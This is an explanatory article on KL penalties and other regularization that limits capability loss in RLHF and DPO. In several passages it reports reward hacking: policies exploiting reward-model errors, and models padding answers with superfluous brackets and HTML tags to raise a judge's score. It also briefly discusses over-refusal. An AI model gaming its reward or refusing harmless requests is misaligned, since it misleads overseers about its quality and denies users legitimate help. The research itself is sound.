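# Regularization for Preserving Capabilities During Preference Fine-Tuning

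## Preference fine-tuning and the loss of capabilities

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model to produce responses that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. It comes late in training, when the model already has most of its knowledge and skills, and it can damage some of them. A model may become more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but worse at translation or at answering questions about a passage. Researchers call this drop in general capabilities the alignment tax. Regularization here means any method that keeps the model close to its earlier state while it learns the preferences, whether through a penalty, a choice of training data, or a limit on how the weights can change.

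### From pretraining to preferences

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Every token counts equally, whatever the quality of the text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text, which is different from doing what someone asks. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of the time, to write a short story in French about a time-travelling frog. They made the request in French, and GPT-3 returned three more story assignments.

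Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of this gap. The loss is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of prompts paired with example responses. The SFT dataset for InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, contained about 13,000 prompts. SFT only trains the model to imitate good responses, and gives it no information about which of two plausible responses is better.

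Preference data supplies that comparison. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, or score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The gap between two scores is the log-odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance and a gap of 2 to 88%. The researchers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

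Policy-gradient methods do this by sampling a response from the model, scoring it with the reward model, and making the response more likely if it scored above some baseline and less likely if it scored below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a separate value model that predicts the score, and it clips each update so that one batch cannot move the model far. PPO uses a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded at once (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. GRPO is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, as in mathematics and code, and the reward is based on correctness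 rather than preference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, without a reward model or fresh samples. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. The increase in a response's likelihood over that copy serves as its reward.

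Developers now combine these stages in various orders. Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The Swiss open model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards before DPO, and its 8-billion-parameter version then gets a further stage based on a published charter of values (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). This variation complicates before-and-after comparisons, because "the model before alignment" can refer to a different point in training in each pipeline.

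### KL divergence

To hold a model near its earlier state one needs a measure of how far it has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes y:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p belongs to the model in training and q to the reference model, a frozen or slowly updated copy, often the model as it stood after SFT. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some preference training the model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is

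0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

and it would be zero if nothing had changed. A KL penalty multiplies this number by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. With β = 0.1 the shift costs about 0.037, so it pays off only if it earns more reward than that. For real responses, which run to hundreds of tokens, the cost adds up token by token.

The divergence is not symmetric. Swapping p and q in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, and the difference grows as p becomes more extreme. If training eliminates "no" altogether, KL(p ‖ q) is ln 2, or 0.693, while KL(q ‖ p) is infinite. Reinforcement learning normally penalizes KL(p ‖ q), so the penalty for dropping an answer that the reference model gave half the time is modest and finite. Pretraining minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model, so the penalty for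 a missing answer has no limit. A KL penalty therefore protects the variety of a model's answers less than one might expect.

### The tax as a difference

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the alignment tax as a subtraction:

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

where the score comes from a suite of general tests. A positive tax is a loss. What number comes out depends heavily on the choice of "before" model and on the choice of tests.

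Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, so any damage from SFT counted as part of the tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used the instruction-tuned model from which RLHF started as their baseline. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of preference training. The choice of baseline changes the result for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The model scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. The tax is therefore −4.2 points (a gain) for DPO, 6.6 for the reinforcement learning that followed, and 2.4 for the two together.

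In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a variant of DPO and measured its performance on three structured tasks using financial filings. Scores fell by 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on JSON output, and 30 on routing. The average drop, about 11 points, is far from all three. The study covers one small model in a narrow domain, but averaging over any benchmark suite can hide differences like these.

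Preference fine-tuning can also improve capabilities. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 74.4 to 86.6 and lifted most other capability scores too. However, for a large part of the preference data, the Olmo team took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the pairs taught competence as well as preferences. Gains from such pairs can hide losses elsewhere, so they don't show that preference training no longer harms capabilities.

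*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) uses a wider definition of the tax. It includes any shift in a model's judgments about other values that comes from training it toward one value, such as security, even if the shift looks desirable. This is a useful warning about side effects, but it measures how values are linked, and a model could score badly on it without losing any ability.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the ordinary loss of capabilities to interference, in which updates that serve the new objective also disturb weights that older skills depend on. They add that poor data, a badly specified objective, miscalibrated refusals and oversensitive benchmarks can also lower scores. Keeping a model close to its starting point addresses interference but does much less to correct a reward that favors the wrong thing.

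### Four things that can change

A model's score may fall because it has lost knowledge or skill and can no longer recall a fact or carry out a proof, however it is asked. The score may also fall because the model's default behaviour has changed, so that it writes longer answers, refuses more often or uses a format that the scoring program cannot parse. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) bases its evaluation suite on this distinction between what a model can do and what it does by default. Calibration and diversity can also deteriorate while accuracy rises, and most benchmarks do not measure them.

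A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an error of 0.17 when its confidence was measured by its own token probabilities. Using the base model's probabilities for the same answers reduced the error to 0.03. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the error fell from 0.34 to 0.11. Because the answers were the same, the overconfidence came from post-training (everything after pretraining), not from the difficulty of the questions. In Olmo 2, which has public checkpoints for each stage,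 every kind of post-training made calibration worse than in the base model.

The cause is less settled. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier work, including that reward models score confident answers higher regardless of correctness, and that preference training concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of valid alternatives. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is the better policy.

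Diversity is the variety among a model's responses to one prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much they differed in meaning. The Instruct version lost 38% of the base model's diversity at SFT, another 23% at DPO and 5% in reinforcement learning, which left it with 34%. The Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 62% at SFT and only 4% at DPO. Since the two versions share a training recipe and differ in data, the loss cannot be attributed to DPO itself. Some of the lost diversity was also not worth keeping, because wrong answers vary too. When only correct answers were counted, about 83% of the drop remained on a test of instruction following but just 38% on a set of programming problems, and the rest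 came from the removal of errors.

### Erased or merely not shown

Forgetting is the loss of an ability or behaviour during further training. The term covers both cases where the ability is gone from the weights and cases where it is still there but ordinary prompts fail to elicit it. The two look identical on a benchmark.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model continued to train on only the new facts, and much later declined permanently. Since the group A facts never reappeared in training, the recovery must have drawn on knowledge that survived the collapse. They think fine-tuning first shifts all the old internal representations in a common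 direction, which hides the old facts but keeps them distinct from one another. In their account, the network's normalization pulls the representations back once the model has learned the new facts, while smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting damage. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

These experiments used next-token training on facts, so they show that hidden forgetting exists and how it can arise, but not how much of the alignment tax it accounts for. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides evidence closer to real post-training by comparing six open base models with their post-trained versions. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts quite well. The models did not distinguish them well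 in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. However, post-training improved answers about whether negated statements were true. Every model's internal states contained the right answer, but several base models answered badly until they were post-trained. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the model turned what it represented into an answer.

Repeated sampling can reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model got 56% right per attempt and the Think version 93%. Given 16 attempts, every checkpoint solved between 94% and 97%. The base model is still much weaker for someone who asks only once, but an ability is easier to recover if the model still has it. Palit and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a different prompt, or brief training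 on a few old examples, was enough. A single score can't distinguish an ability that is gone from one that is harder to elicit.

### The other axis: alignment retained

Any method that preserves capabilities might do so by preventing the model from learning the preferences. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much alignment remains, and they have several imperfect ways to do so.

The preference win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed opponent. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a win rate means little without knowing the opponent. People also disagree about which response is better; InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

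Average reward is easier to measure because the reward model scores the outputs, but it is less reliable because training optimizes it directly. InstructGPT-style reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy, which leaves many errors that a model can exploit. Without an independent check, rising reward is weak evidence of better alignment.

Evaluators measure safety by sending a model harmful requests and counting the unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used SORRY-Bench to test the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at several stages of training. The unsafe rate was 39.0% in the base model, fell to 3.0% after Instruct SFT, rose at the DPO stage, and was 3.9% at the end of training. On the Olmo team's own safety suite, the same model's score improved slightly at DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, so whether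 preference training helped or hurt safety here depends on the test used.

A model that refuses everything would pass such safety tests, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Xu and colleagues sensibly report over-refusal for Apertus 1.5 separately from its safety benchmarks.

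Studies differ on whether truthfulness belongs to alignment or to general capability. Ouyang and colleagues treated it as part of alignment, and reported that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of tasks that should have relied on a supplied text, against 41% for GPT-3. Sun and colleagues list it among the general capabilities that safety training can harm. The same improvement in truthfulness could therefore count as better alignment in one study and as an avoided loss of capability in another.

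### Why a single point proves little

The simplest way to lower the alignment tax is to train less. Lin and colleagues tracked OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, through RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell. Stopping early preserved some capability but gave up some reward, and the several forms of regularization they tested had the same tradeoff.

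Suppose a new penalty cuts the tax from 6 points to 3 while the win rate slips from 70% to 62%. If an ordinary run, stopped halfway, also has a win rate of 62% and a tax of 3, the penalty has done no better than early stopping. Comparing the methods requires running each at several strengths and plotting capability against alignment. The Pareto front consists of the results that no other available result beats on one measure without being worse on the other. A method is an improvement where its front lies beyond that of early stopping. If two fronts cross, the better method depends on how much alignment the developer wants.

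Chen and Shen divide each side effect by the gain on the target so that strong and weak interventions can be compared. This ratio can be misleading for capabilities, because capability losses don't always grow in proportion to gains on the target. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, for example, common-sense scores rose before they fell.

### Why the tax matters for alignment

Ouyang and colleagues explained in 2022 why this loss of capabilities, or "tax", matters: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." If aligned models are worse at the work people want done, users and developers have a motive to prefer less aligned ones, and the motive strengthens as the work becomes more valuable. The computation required for fine-tuning was a minor obstacle by comparison. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

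Aligned models are more useful assistants than raw base models, which hardly anyone deploys in that role. But developers usually choose between more and less alignment training of the same model, and a difference of a few points on a coding test could well decide that choice.

Methods for reducing the loss of capabilities differ in what they constrain, such as the model's weights or its outputs. These categories overlap because limiting changes to the weights also limits changes to the outputs.

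| What it constrains | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL penalty | Charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from the reference model's |
| Outputs | Anchoring terms in DPO, such as an SFT retention term | Keep the chosen responses likely while DPO widens their lead over the rejected ones |
| Data | On-policy data | Trains on responses sampled from the model itself instead of text from other writers |
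| Data | Replay, including a pretraining mix | Trains again on examples from earlier stages |
| Weights | Weight interpolation | Averages the parameters from before and after alignment training |
| Weights | Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and constrained updates | Restrict the directions in which the weights can move |

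## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines the reward with a KL penalty. The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training (the "policy"), π_ref is the reference model, x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from π, and r is the reward. The formula comes from control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to fine-tune language models with it, in 2019, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With β at zero the reference model drops out of the objective, and nothing in it discourages forgetting.

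### From whole responses to single tokens

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio between the two models is therefore a sum over tokens, and training code can charge for each token separately:

charge at token t = β · [ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before t. With β = 0.1, a token to which the model gives probability 0.6 and the reference model 0.3 costs 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.07. A token that the model now finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small refund. In the usual arrangement, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response and the KL charges fall along the way.

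Splitting the KL penalty across tokens does not change the objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that the expected per-token penalties add up to the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, provided later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

### The optimum for a given β

For a single prompt, the objective is Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. Define a new distribution

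π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

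Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.035 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.962 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.96 |
| KL from the reference model (nats) | | 0 | 0.34 | 2.1 |

At β = 1 the weights are 0.7, 0.2 · e and 0.1 · e², and dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities shown. KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 nearly doubles the average reward, but it also makes the KL divergence from the starting model six times as large, and the model almost never gives the answer it used to prefer.

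At this optimum, the odds between two responses differ from those in the reference model by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Real training only approximates the optimum, because one set of weights has to serve every prompt.

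### Estimating the divergence

Computing the exact divergence would mean summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from sampled responses. In the earlier example, the model answered "yes" with probability 0.9 and the reference model with 0.5. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) of the sampled response, which is 0.588 for "yes" and −1.609 for "no". Another estimator, K3, is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π, which is 0.143 for "yes" and 2.391 for "no". Since the model answers "yes" nine times in ten, both estimators average 0.368, the true divergence. K3 is popular because it is never negative and varies less than K1 when the two models are close.

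An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still have a biased gradient. Changing the weights changes the expected penalty by altering both which responses the model samples and the estimate for any given response. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, which accounts only for the change in sampling, while GRPO adds it to the loss and accounts only for the change in the estimate.

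*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) works out how this affects each estimator. For K1, the shift in the estimate averages to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but adds only noise in the loss. K3 is biased in both places. In the loss, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token, so a standard GRPO run in effect penalizes that divergence instead of the KL(π ‖ π_ref) in its stated objective.

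They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained steadily, but K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, and for Llama it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. A setting that many users never look at can therefore matter on subjects outside the training data. However, these figures compare two penalties and don't measure how much either model forgot.

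The ranking may not hold for other kinds of models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the estimators on a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. K1 let the model drift without limit, and K3 produced spikes in the gradient. Training was stable with K2, which is half the squared log-ratio.

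### Changing β or the reference during training

Because the right β depends on the reward scale, some developers set a target KL divergence instead. The training code raises β when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this adaptive β as common and cites Ziegler and colleagues for it.

β can also follow a schedule. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training models to write database queries, starts with β = 0.005, drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. With Gemma 4 E4B, Google's small open model, this gave about 2% better accuracy than no penalty at all. It also slowed the loss of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. In the unpenalized run it collapsed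 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, so the penalty seems to have been most useful early on.

The reference model can change as well. In a long run a fixed reference holds the model back more and more as it improves. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent snapshot of the model and restarts the optimizer. (WARP, a weight-averaging method, uses a moving average of the model's weights as its reference instead.)

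A reset removes the KL penalty for all earlier drift. If training reaches the optimum before every reset, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.25, which is 2.1 nats from the original model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule that i rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/i. Resets therefore weaken the penalty's ability to preserve the original model's capabilities.

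Resetting the reference model during training can still improve alignment. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarize Reddit posts and evaluated the results with a larger reward model. Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed KL coefficient β, however small, matched that. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, resets made no real difference (82.5% without them, 82.0% with them). The researchers propose that continued training after the reward levels off moves the model to regions where the reward model is more accurate. They tested only summarization, so the results don't show whether the models kept their other abilities.

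### What the penalty leaves unprotected

The expectation in the objective is taken over the training prompts. If those are all chat requests, the penalty measures only the difference between the two models' chat responses, and a change that ruins translation is not penalized unless it also shows up in chat. The penalty does protect translation somewhat, because the same weights are used for both tasks, and drift on the new task can even predict forgetting elsewhere. But this protection is incomplete, and Ouyang and colleagues could not fully undo InstructGPT's performance losses by raising β alone.

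KL also measures how far probabilities have moved, regardless of whether the move was an improvement. Correcting a false answer that the reference model gives 90% of the time incurs the same penalty as corrupting an equally likely true one. A small divergence is not necessarily safe, either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, whereas other changes would increase KL without affecting the reward.

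The penalty also limits learning. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, accuracy reaches only 73% at β = 1 but exceeds 99.99% at β = 0.1. In theory, then, the small coefficients common today have a negligible effect on final accuracy, but the penalty still slows training. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, both stable versions of the penalty gave better results at lower β.

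### Exploiting the reward model

The KL penalty also limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors, a function that has little to do with forgetting. A reward model learns mostly from responses that the policy generated before reinforcement learning, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues measured this in a setup that avoided the cost of human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimized GPT-3-style models against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising as training went on, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

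R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model, among other things. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and by the time the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the entire gain is gone. Larger reward models and more preference data postponed the decline. A larger policy did not bring it forward: models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The same formula also fits the win rates of DPO and related methods, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports.

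The KL penalty helped surprisingly little in experiments by Gao and colleagues. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Its effect on the gold score was equivalent to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and that PPO already restrains each update, which slows the drift even without the penalty.

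Later results are more favorable to the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model, tuned the penalty strength, and stopped each run early based on its win rate on training prompts. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers was 26% before reinforcement learning, 44% after it with no penalty, and 53% after it with a KL penalty. The penalty clearly provided a benefit that early stopping alone did not. One possible reason is that they took a single step per batch, without PPO's clipping, so nothing else limited how much the policy changed in an unpenalized run.

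How well a KL penalty can work also depends on the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 10,000 points, and the reference model produces that response once in 100 million attempts. A policy that produces it once in a thousand attempts gains 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. If another response is overrated by a million points and occurs once in a trillion attempts, a policy can gain the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the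 reference model. A larger β can't rule these policies out, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that an adaptive β with a fixed KL target would make this outcome likely.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises utility without bound. To find out whether this case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on text sampled from a chat model looked roughly normal, which is a light-tailed distribution. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

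The independence assumption is the weak point, since real reward models' errors probably depend on response quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, avoids the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

### Diversity

At the optimum, answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so in theory the penalty should preserve variety among correct answers. In practice, how much variety survives depends heavily on the penalty coefficient β. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million parameters on mathematics data that included worked solutions in three formats, two in code and one in prose, then ran PPO on GSM8K with a program checking the answers. At β = 0.001, the model settled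 on one code format within the first pass over the data. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had slipped by the end of training. At β = 0.01, some prose solutions survived, single-attempt accuracy was about as good, and the 64-attempt score held steady.

A rough calculation shows how a tenfold change in β could matter this much. If the model can choose a format but cannot change its accuracy within each one, a one-percentage-point advantage in accuracy multiplies a format's odds by exp(0.01/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.01 and about 22,000 at β = 0.001, so under the smaller penalty a one-point difference can eliminate every format but one.

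The KL penalty did not preserve variety under GRPO, where the model converged on a single format even at β = 0.01. This is odd, because GRPO's version of the penalty in effect discourages the model from abandoning answers that are likely under the reference model. The evidence that the penalty preserves variety therefore comes from PPO with very small models.

### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

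In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the KL penalty (β = 0). For every pretraining mixture, the model performed about as well as with β = 0.001 and converged on the same format, so at that scale a coefficient of 0.001 was already close to no penalty.

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning recipe, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because reward models can be exploited. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the projects that dropped the penalty when using rule-based rewards, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability.

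Removing the penalty can make training less stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty in prolonged training because it sustained entropy better than the alternatives tried. Shah and colleagues found it useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses written by slightly older copies of itself. Qwen3-4B was unstable without a penalty and steady at β = 0.005, provided the estimator was suitable. These reasons for keeping the penalty concern stable training, not preserving older abilities.

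The case for removing the KL penalty depends on having a reward that is hard to exploit, which preference rewards are not. Ackermann and colleagues compared the same family of models under three kinds of reward. The last column shows gradient regularization, their alternative, which penalizes steep gradients instead of distance from the reference model.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5 size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
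|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model (win rate, %) | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule that checks the answer (GSM8K accuracy, %) | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model as judge (GSM8K accuracy, %) | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

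The KL penalty helped at every size when the reward came from a learned reward model, but it made no difference or did harm when the reward was rule-based. With a judge model, the larger policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, and unpenalized models learned to raise the judge's scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. The practice of setting β to zero therefore does not extend to learned preference rewards, at least for models of this size. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row of the table, so the KL penalty may not be the best option. But gradient regularization does not limit how far the model moves, and the table shows only performance on the trained task, so these results are not evidence that it preserves older abilities.

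### Penalizing only the balance among correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, introduces correctness-conditioned KL, or CoKL. CoKL applies the KL penalty to prompts that test the capabilities it is meant to preserve, and does not penalize improvements.

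The method starts from the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalizes the loss of answers that the reference model used to give. For any question with right and wrong answers, this divergence splits into three costs. One is for changing the overall chance of being right, one for changing the proportions among right answers, and one for changing the proportions among wrong answers. CoKL keeps only the cost for right answers:

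L_CoKL = KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺)

where the plus sign means that only correct answers count, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. In the three-response example, let B and C be correct and A wrong. A model that abandons A and gives B two-thirds of the time and C one-third has kept the reference model's 2:1 ratio, so CoKL charges it nothing. The standard penalty would charge it for 1.2 nats.

The researchers first trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, then on general chat with a learned reward model. Between the two stages, they had the mathematics-trained model answer 512 old problems eight times each and stored the results, except for problems it never solved. Each step of chat training then combined the usual GRPO update on chat prompts with a CoKL update on a few stored problems. The CoKL update makes the stored correct answers more likely and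 the current model's own correct answers less likely, and the two effects cancel when the proportions match. If the current model gets a problem wrong all eight times, the update only makes the stored answers more likely, which helps the model recover. This happened for 16% of problem groups with the smallest model and 3% with the largest.

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, followed by chat reward. Every KL method in the table applies its penalty only to the stored mathematics problems, not to the chat prompts.

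| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| GRPO, no KL | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Full KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Full KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Training on stored correct answers | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

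Without a penalty, chat training sharply lowered mathematics scores, especially for the smallest model, which lost 42 of its 46 points. CoKL reduced the drop from 41.8 points to 9.5 at 0.6B, from 23.5 to 6.0 at 1.7B, and from 13.8 to 7.5 at 4B. Chat reward was slightly higher with CoKL than without a penalty at all three sizes, so the smaller drops were not a result of learning less from chat training.

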